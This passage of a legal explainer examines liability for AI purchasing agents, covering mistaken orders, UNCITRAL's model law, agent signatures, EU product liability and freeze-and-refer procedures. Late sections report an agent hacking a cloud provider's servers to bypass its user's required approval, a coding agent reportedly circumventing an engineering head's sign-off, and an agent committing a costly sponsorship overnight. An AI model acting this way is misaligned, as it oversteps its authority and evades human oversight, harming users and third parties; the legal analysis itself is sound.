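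This rule doesn't fit the pallet order, because an agent, not a person, made the mistake. It could also work against the café. Suppose the agent buys by exchanging messages with the owner of a small roastery, who types a price of 2 euros a bag instead of 20. If the agent accepts at once, the owner may be able to cancel. If it first repeats the price and asks her to confirm, she has had a chance to correct it and may no longer be able to cancel. Besides preventing bad contracts, pausing before accepting can therefore help the café keep a good one.

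Stanford Law School asks whether these provisions could mean that no purchase by an AI agent is final until its user has had a chance to review it, in effect a cooling-off period, and how long that period should last. Courts seem unlikely to go that far for sales between businesses, because a coffee roaster that had already shipped an order would bear the risk of mistakes by its customer's software.

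### The model law on unexpected actions

UNCITRAL adopted its model law in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to all states that December. It has no legal force until a legislature enacts it. Over one hundred jurisdictions have enacted UNCITRAL's earlier texts on electronic commerce (UN Information Service, 2024), but that figure does not cover the new model law. The café should check whether the law that governs its supply contract includes the new model law.

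Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. Without such an agreement, it attributes an action to the person who uses the system to carry it out. This applies even if the user didn't know about the action or expect its outcome.

Article 8 deals with unexpected actions directly. The roaster can't rely on the agent's order if both of these conditions hold:

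- the café could not reasonably have expected the order, and
- the roaster knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the café didn't expect it.

UNCITRAL explains that this covers systems that work as designed but produce a surprising result, as well as programming errors, transmission errors and third-party interference. It doesn't cover a person's typing mistakes. The covered cases closely resemble the triggers that Subirana and Bain proposed nearly 20 years earlier.

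Article 8 would help the café if the roaster knew of the mistake or should have suspected it, but not if the order looked normal to the roaster. Unlike Singapore's rule on voidable contracts, it doesn't require unconscionable conduct. Legislatures can leave the article out, because UNCITRAL made it optional, and the parties can agree that it won't apply.

It's hard to say whether Article 8 would have reversed the result in Singapore. A price 250 times the market rate is a strong sign of an unexpected action. But B2C2 could have argued that the irreversibility clause was an agreement to the contrary, and that its staff could not have recognised the problem while they were asleep.

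A freeze-and-refer procedure can damage the café's case under Article 8. Suppose the agent notices the word "pallet", freezes and asks the manager, who approves the order without reading it carefully. The café can no longer say that the order was unexpected, because a person saw and approved it. Similarly, if the agent reported in March that the unit of sale had changed and nobody acted on the alert, the roaster can argue that the café should have expected the pallets in April.

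#### Telling the roaster about the limits

The café can improve its position by telling the roaster what its agent may do. The roaster cannot tell from a 2,500-euro limit it has never seen that an order for 16,000 euros is a mistake. But if the supply contract states that the agent has no authority to order more than 2,500 euros of coffee, the roaster should recognise the pallet order as unauthorised, even if it sells that many pallets every day.

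This strengthens the café's legal position more than most improvements to the agent would, and it takes only one sentence. It could also prevent the mistaken order, because the roaster can set its website to reject anything above the limit.

Standard contract terms for automated purchases may soon be available. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a set drafted for businesses at the European Law Institute. The institute had not yet approved the May draft.

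### Signatures by agents and payment mandates

Some contracts need a stronger signature than a name at the end of an email. The European Union's eIDAS Regulation of 2014 defines an *advanced electronic signature*, which must identify the signatory and reveal any later change to the document. There must also be a high level of confidence that the signatory can use the signing key under their sole control.

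Sole control is difficult when an agent does the signing. If the manager gives the agent her personal key and it signs an order on a supplier's server at two in the morning, her sole control of the key is doubtful. The regulation also allows companies to use an *electronic seal*, which shows that a document came from the company, not that a particular person signed it. An advanced seal requires control of the key but not sole control, so it suits a purchasing agent better.

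A signature that falls short of this standard doesn't make the order invalid. Under the regulation, courts can't reject a signature merely because it is electronic or a simpler kind, and an ordinary coffee purchase needs no signature at all. The café therefore can't get out of the pallet order by showing that the manager didn't have sole control of the key.

Even so, the program that enforces the limits, not the agent, should hold the key. Otherwise, anyone who takes over the agent can also produce the company's signature.

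Payment companies and technology firms have been developing signed instructions for shopping agents since 2025. Google announced one such system, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September of that year. Its first version used signed digital documents called *mandates*:

- An *intent mandate* records what the user wants and under what conditions, such as a maximum price, so that the agent can buy while the user is away.
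- A *cart mandate* records the user's approval of exact items at an exact price.
- A *payment mandate* tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part, and whether the user was present.

Google described the result as a non-repudiable audit trail. The trail is technical proof, and its legal effect depends on what the mandate contains. If the café's intent mandate allows purchases up to 1,000 euros and the roaster sees it before accepting an order for 16,000, the mandate is evidence that the roaster should have known of the mistake. If the mandate contains only the words "buy coffee", it gives the roaster no warning.

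If the agent freezes and the manager then signs a cart mandate for 20 pallets at 16,000 euros, the roaster has excellent evidence that she approved exactly that order. The signing screen should therefore show the unit of sale and the total at least as clearly as a good referral does.

### Records that can settle the dispute

Every rule described here depends on what someone knew, expected or agreed to at a particular time, which the company may have to prove years later.

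| Record | What it can help prove |
|---|---|
| Initial settings and every later change, with reasons | What the company authorised and could reasonably have expected |
| The limits sent to the roaster, with proof of receipt | What the roaster knew about the agent's authority |
| The trigger log, including checks that found nothing | Whether the agent followed the agreed procedure |
| The product page and checkout page as the agent received them | Whether the page showed "pallets", and how clearly |
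| The referral and the user's answer, with times | Whether a person approved the order, and what that person saw |
| The time at which the roaster accepted | Whether anybody's knowledge came early enough |

Boonen's fallback price shows why the history of a setting matters. He first chose a very high number, then reduced it to 50 bitcoin and later to 10. The trial judge examined these changes and accepted that he had legitimate reasons for them. Boonen had also changed the software's code on 13 April 2017, the same day Quoine forgot to update its own program, and B2C2 had to explain the coincidence.

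A log is weaker evidence if the company could have edited it afterwards. To reduce this problem, the program can calculate a digital fingerprint of each day's log and send it to an outside service that records the time. If someone later changes the log, its fingerprint will no longer match the one sent. A match shows that the log has not changed since then, but not that the agent recorded everything.

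The company can't keep only the favourable records. If it preserves the alert the manager answered well and loses the one she ignored, a court may count the loss against it. UNCITRAL lists operation logs and malfunction reports among the information that other laws may require a party to disclose, but notes that a company may be unable to get them if an outside provider runs the system. The café should therefore make sure its contract with the agent's supplier gives it access to the logs.

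### When the freeze comes too late

The café's legal position depends far more on when the agent freezes than on how well the procedure works afterwards.

| When the agent freezes | Legal position | What the manager can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before it sends the order | No contract | Order 20 bags, or nothing |
| After sending the order but before the roaster accepts | Usually only an offer | Withdraw it at once |
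| After the roaster accepts | A contract for 20 pallets | Ask to cancel, use any right of return, or prove that the roaster knew of the mistake |

In the middle row's case, a quick referral has legal value. Under the common law, a buyer can normally withdraw an offer until the seller accepts it. Even if the roaster disputes the withdrawal, it can't claim that the order looked normal, because the manager phoned to report the mistake before there was a contract.

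On a website that accepts orders instantly, this opportunity lasts less than a second. The café could ask the roaster for a delay, such as an hour in which either side can cancel any order above 1,000 euros. That would give the manager an hour to answer a referral, but it would help only if someone is awake to read it.

A fast referral can still save money after acceptance, because a roaster may agree to cancel for a small fee before it packs the coffee but probably won't after it has sent 20 pallets. Cancellation depends on the roaster's goodwill or the contract. If the roaster refuses, the company has to show that the roaster knew of the mistake, should have known of it where the law provides relief for that, or skipped a check that both had agreed to use. A freeze doesn't remove the need to show one of these, so it protects the user mainly by preventing the contract and rarely provides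 a way out of one.

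## Liability for damage the agent causes

The law of mistake decides whether the café company must honour a bad contract, but other rules apply when its agent harms somebody who has no contract with the company. Suppose the agent books a delivery on a courier's website, and the courier has just added a choice of vehicles to its form. The agent has no check for this change and picks an 18-tonne lorry. The lorry gets stuck in the narrow lane behind the café and knocks down a neighbour's garden wall, which costs 5,000 euros to rebuild. The café company loses only 50 euros, because its coffee arrives late.

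The neighbour could claim *negligence*, meaning that the café company or the agent's supplier was careless. He could also claim that the agent was a defective product, for which a supplier can be liable even if it wasn't careless. In either case, he would probably argue that the agent should have stopped and asked when the form changed.

### Weighing a precaution against the harm

In the American account that Heckman and Wobbrock gave in 1999, the injured person has to prove that the agent's designer failed to use reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The harm must also be of a kind the designer could reasonably have foreseen. One common test of reasonable care weighs the probability and size of an injury against the burden of preventing it. If *P* is the probability, *L* the loss and *B* the burden, leaving out a precaution is careless when

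*B* < *P* × *L*

This is known as the Hand formula, after the American judge Learned Hand. The stopping rule, *R* < *q* × *d* × *L*, has the same form. The cost of a referral, *R*, is the burden, and the only extra term is *d*, the share of mistakes that the manager catches.

The two tests can still give different answers, because the café's stopping rule counts only the café's losses. With 50 euros at stake, a referral that costs 4 euros and a manager who catches 80% of mistakes, the agent should ask about the vehicle only if the chance of a mistake is above 10%. Including possible damage to the neighbour's wall lowers the threshold to about 0.1%. If the real chance is 1%, an agent that counts only the café's losses will go ahead with a booking that a court could well call careless. A company that wants its triggers to help in a negligence case should therefore include other people's losses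 in *L*.

A court would probably also look at the agent's whole design, not only at one booking. Suppose 1,000 cafés use the same agent, each books 50 deliveries a year, and one booking in 50,000 causes 5,000 euros of damage to somebody's property. A check on the vehicle field would prevent 90% of this damage, or 4,500 euros a year on average. The check costs the supplier 1,000 euros a year to maintain and produces 100 referrals at 4 euros each, for a total of 1,400 euros. On these figures, the supplier is careless to leave it out. A single café that paid for its own check would spend 1,000 euros a year to prevent an average of 4.50 euros of damage, which nobody could reasonably expect.

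The argument about missing triggers is therefore usually stronger against the supplier. The café company is more likely to be liable for things it controls, such as giving the agent an unsuitable task, setting its limits too wide or ignoring its referrals.

A supplier can't rely on the defence that its competitors' agents don't freeze either. Heckman and Wobbrock warned that when technology changes fast, following custom is no defence once the custom becomes unreasonable, and that the standard of care rises as designs improve.

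They were more lenient about foreseeability, and thought that an agent's ability to learn might be enough to excuse its designer, who could not foresee every way it might adapt. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a paper from a working group convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, records an argument against this. The law generally requires the type of harm to have been foreseeable, but not how it came about. Nobody had to foresee the courier's new form, as long as property damage from a bad delivery booking was foreseeable. Some members went further and suggested that the people who build and use agents can foresee unexpected behaviour too, because agents are known for it.

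### The freeze as a safer design

Under American *strict products liability*, the seller of a defective product can be liable for the harm it causes even if the seller took reasonable care. According to Heckman and Wobbrock, most states in 1999 considered a design defective if the seller could have removed the risk without seriously reducing the product's usefulness. Some states instead judged a design by whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and a few accepted either test.

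A claimant is more likely to meet the usefulness test by naming a specific missing trigger, ideally a narrow and inexpensive check, than by complaining that the agent should have been more careful. An agent that freezes when a delivery form has a field it doesn't recognise is still useful. It would be much harder to argue that the agent should have frozen at any change to any page, because websites change all the time and it would hardly ever finish a purchase. The supplier's false-alarm figures are therefore relevant evidence.

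In 1999, strict products liability did not cover most of the mistakes a purchasing agent makes. It applied only to tangible products. Mass-market software would probably have qualified, but a custom-designed agent or one used to deliver a service might not have. Most states also excluded *purely economic loss*, meaning lost money without injury or property damage. Damage to the garden wall would count as property damage, but a duplicate order or a 16,000-euro bill for unwanted coffee would not.

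Some claimants are now testing the first of these limits. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) describes American lawsuits against the chatbot company Character Technologies, one of which includes a strict liability claim. The clearest change, however, is in Europe.

### The EU's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud, so a supplier can't avoid the rules by selling its agent as an online service. A company that develops an agent for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

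These rules don't apply to any agent yet, because they cover only products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved that date one day earlier. The previous directive, from 1985, still governs older products. Member states must write the new rules into national law. By July 2026, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so and twelve others had drafts, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*.

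The directive helps the neighbour much more than the café company. Only individuals, not companies, can claim under it, and only for injury, damage to property or loss of data. It excludes purely economic loss, professional data and property used exclusively for professional purposes. The neighbour could claim for his wall, and a family could claim if a household agent deleted its photographs, unless the family could restore them for free. PocketOS could not have claimed for its deleted database, and the café company can't use the directive to recover the price of 20 pallets.

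Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Several provisions are relevant to whether an agent should freeze, though none expressly requires it to. Some are in the recitals, a non-binding introduction that courts use to interpret the directive.

| Subject | Rule | Consequence for a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Lost connection (recital) | A product that depends on the internet can be defective if it becomes unsafe when the connection drops | The agent needs a safe way to halt |
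| Warnings (recital) | A warning can't make a defective product safe | "The agent may make mistakes" doesn't replace a missing check |
| Careless use (recital) | Foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration | The supplier should expect some careless approvals |
| Acts of third parties | They don't reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defect | If a stranger exploits a defect in the agent, the supplier still owes the injured person full compensation |
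| Missing evidence | Courts presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence | Withholding the trigger log can lose the case |
| Better versions | A later improvement doesn't by itself make the earlier version defective | The supplier can add a trigger without conceding that the old agent was unsafe |
| Contract terms | They can't limit or exclude this liability to the injured person | A disclaimer offers no protection |

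A supplier can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This seems a weak defence for a missing trigger, because it is widely known that website forms change. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that draft national laws differ on this defence.

#### The AI Act's stop requirement

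Courts will also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act may supply such a requirement. It requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that stops it in a safe state.

This offers the neighbour limited help. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet because the EU has postponed them. The high-risk class covers uses such as hiring and public benefits, and is unlikely to include ordering coffee. Article 14 also concerns a stop that a person triggers, so a supplier could include a stop button and still sell an agent with no triggers for stopping itself.

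### "The agent did it by itself"

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who developed, modified or used artificial intelligence can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In California, the café company and the supplier can therefore no longer defend themselves by saying that neither of them chose the lorry. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025. It sets no start date, but most California bills take effect on the following 1 January, according to the bill-tracking site GovBuddy's *AB 316*, so it has very probably applied since the start of 2026.

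The change is smaller than it sounds. Heckman and Wobbrock had already reported that such defences had not succeeded. The neighbour must still prove his claim, and the defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame somebody else. The supplier might argue that the driver should have refused to enter the lane, or that the café company ignored a referral about the new form. The court could then divide the blame based on the record of freezes and answers.

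### An agent that knew it should ask

IMDA's working group tested the law on a hypothetical case that closely resembles a failed freeze. A user, Alice, tells her personal AI agent to ask her before taking any high-impact action. She then asks it to enrol her in a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The agent needs a document with her details, but the cloud service that stores it is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into the cloud company's servers. The company loses money, other customers' documents become public, and some of those customers suffer identity theft.

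The agent's written reasoning shows that it considered the hack a high-impact action and would normally have consulted Alice, but she was asleep and the class might have filled up. Although the agent recognised the trigger for stopping, nothing forced it to stop. One member described a similar real incident, in which a coding agent needed approval from a head of engineering who was off work in another time zone, and found a way around the requirement.

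The group went through what each party controlled:

- The model's developer could have trained it to follow instructions and to refuse illegal actions.
- The company that built the assistant could have tested how it handled such instructions and provided controls for human oversight.
- Alice could have watched the agent work, but the group doubted that a non-technical user should have to do this constantly.
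- The cloud company's own security would matter too, since weak security could reduce its claim.

Even so, the victims might recover nothing by suing for negligence. The builder might be too distant from strangers to owe them a duty of care, and a hack is a remote consequence of booking a class. The group accepted that the incident could have happened even if everyone had taken reasonable care.

That conclusion is probably too generous to the builder. Programs exist that block certain actions until the user approves them, even if the model wouldn't wait for approval. A claimant could argue that the builder left out a cheap precaution, although such a program would have to cover the route the agent used for the hack.

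The group also considered strict liability. In one version, the developer, the builder and the company deploying the agent would share liability, and one of them would pay the victim and then recover money from the others. This would spare victims a technical dispute about fault, but some members objected that it would treat careful and careless companies alike. A company could not defeat a victim's claim by showing that its agent had a freeze-and-refer procedure. The procedure would still prevent some accidents, and it might reduce the company's final share of the damages.

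In a group of more than 20 people, most thought existing common law could deal with many cases, while others were more worried about the difficulty of proving what went wrong inside an agent. The group included people from Google, Meta and OpenAI, which have an interest in how liability is decided, although the members didn't speak for their employers. The paper makes no specific policy recommendations.

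### A proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao proposes a more definite standard of care for American courts. It is a scholar's proposal and not the law anywhere. A "Reasonable Agent" would have to do four things:

1. Describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it. This covers actions that are irreversible, affect third parties, involve substantial money or have legal consequences.
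2. Show how certain it is and where its information came from.
3. Check during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
4. Keep records that reveal any later tampering.

One of Yao's examples comes from a *New York Times* report. A man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He couldn't pay that, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

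Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, because the user set the goal and the agent chose the means. A client generally isn't liable for a contractor's careless methods, so Yao would hold the developer or deployer responsible if the agent had no spending cap or confirmation step. If the user had knowingly let the agent make payments at its own discretion, he would share the blame.

A human contractor is liable for his own carelessness, but an agent has no money and can't be sued. Making the supplier liable instead may be a sensible policy, but contractor law alone doesn't justify it. Comparing the agent to a contractor also doesn't settle whether the man owed the organisers the sponsorship fee, which is a question of contract.

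The standard would be fairly easy to apply, because a court can check whether a confirmation step exists without understanding how the model works. But the step's existence is weak evidence that it protects anyone. Yao accepts that users may get used to confirming everything and that researchers still need to test the standard.

Yao's agent asks before certain kinds of action, while the agent in Subirana and Bain's 2005 proposal stops when something has gone wrong. The lorry booking looked routine and cost little, so it might not have counted as high-risk. A trigger for unfamiliar form fields would have made the agent stop.

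Neither Yao nor IMDA's group cites a court ruling on a freeze-and-refer procedure. The closest decision IMDA discusses is the Singapore case about B2C2's trades, which concerned contracts and deterministic software. Yao acknowledges that the proposed framework is untested against court outcomes. The arguments here about how a court would treat a missing or ignored freeze are therefore predictions based on older rules.

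### How the procedure can create liability

A freeze-and-refer procedure can also make its owner's legal position worse, most obviously because an ignored referral can prove what the company knew, as it can in a contract dispute. But a company can be negligent even if it was never told of a problem. Negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have done, and Heckman and Wobbrock note that a designer's unawareness of doing anything wrong is no excuse. An ignored referral is also fairly harmless if the agent stays frozen, because the result is a delay rather than damage.

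A company that ignores a referral can also lose its own claim against the supplier. Heckman and Wobbrock give the example of an injured user who was 90% at fault. Some American states would let the user recover 10% of the damages, but in states with a 50% threshold the user would get nothing.

*Approvals can move the blame to somebody who couldn't judge the question.* A supplier might send the manager the message "Vehicle class 4 selected. Approve?" and later argue that the booking was her decision. IMDA's working document lists failing to review an action properly among the errors a user can make. But an approval deserves weight only if the person had the facts and knowledge to decide. Yao would count a user's waiver of controls only if it was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk, and IMDA's group suggested judging Alice as a reasonable non-technical user. Under the EU directive,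 the manager's approval wouldn't reduce the neighbour's claim against the supplier of a defective agent, because to him she is a third party. The supplier might still try to recover part of the money from her company.

A supplier's triggers can also become evidence against it. Suppose its agents had reported the courier's new form 400 times before the accident, and the supplier had switched that trigger off because customers complained. The log would show that the supplier knew of the danger and had a working precaution. Logging less to avoid such evidence is risky in the EU, where courts will presume a defect if the supplier fails to disclose relevant evidence or leaves out logging that the law requires. Yao likewise proposes that missing logs should count against whoever controlled them. The supplier is better off recording why it changed a trigger and what replaced it. If it had narrowed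 the trigger because 399 of the 400 alarms were harmless, the log might help its defence.

Halting can itself cause harm. A late coffee delivery is mostly an economic loss, which the parties can deal with in their contract. But if an agent that orders insulin for a care home freezes on Friday because the pharmacy has redesigned its website, and nobody reads the referral until Monday, the freeze could be the careless act. The Hand formula applies here too, but the burden includes the harm from stopping. Reasonable care for such an agent probably requires a referral that reaches somebody within minutes and an emergency order that a person has approved in advance.

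The hardest question is who is liable for behaviour that the agent learned after the sale. Heckman and Wobbrock suggested in 1999 that a designer might argue that it couldn't have foreseen such behaviour. That defence will be much weaker in the EU. According to the recitals of the EU directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. A supplier normally escapes liability for a defect that arose after the sale, unless the defect comes from software within its control, including updates and learning algorithms.

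If an agent's learning amounts to a *substantial modification*, the directive treats the agent as reaching the market again on the date of the change. An agent sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules, and the ten-year period for bringing claims would start again. Where product-safety rules set no other threshold, a modification is substantial only if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

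This gives the supplier a good reason to fix an outer limit before the sale. If the supplier has assessed the agent for orders of up to 2,500 euros, a café that raises its adjustable limit from 1,000 to 1,500 is using the agent as the supplier foresaw. If the café removes the outer limit and connects the agent to a fleet of delivery robots, the change is probably substantial. A company that makes a substantial change outside the supplier's control and then puts the agent into service is liable as a manufacturer.
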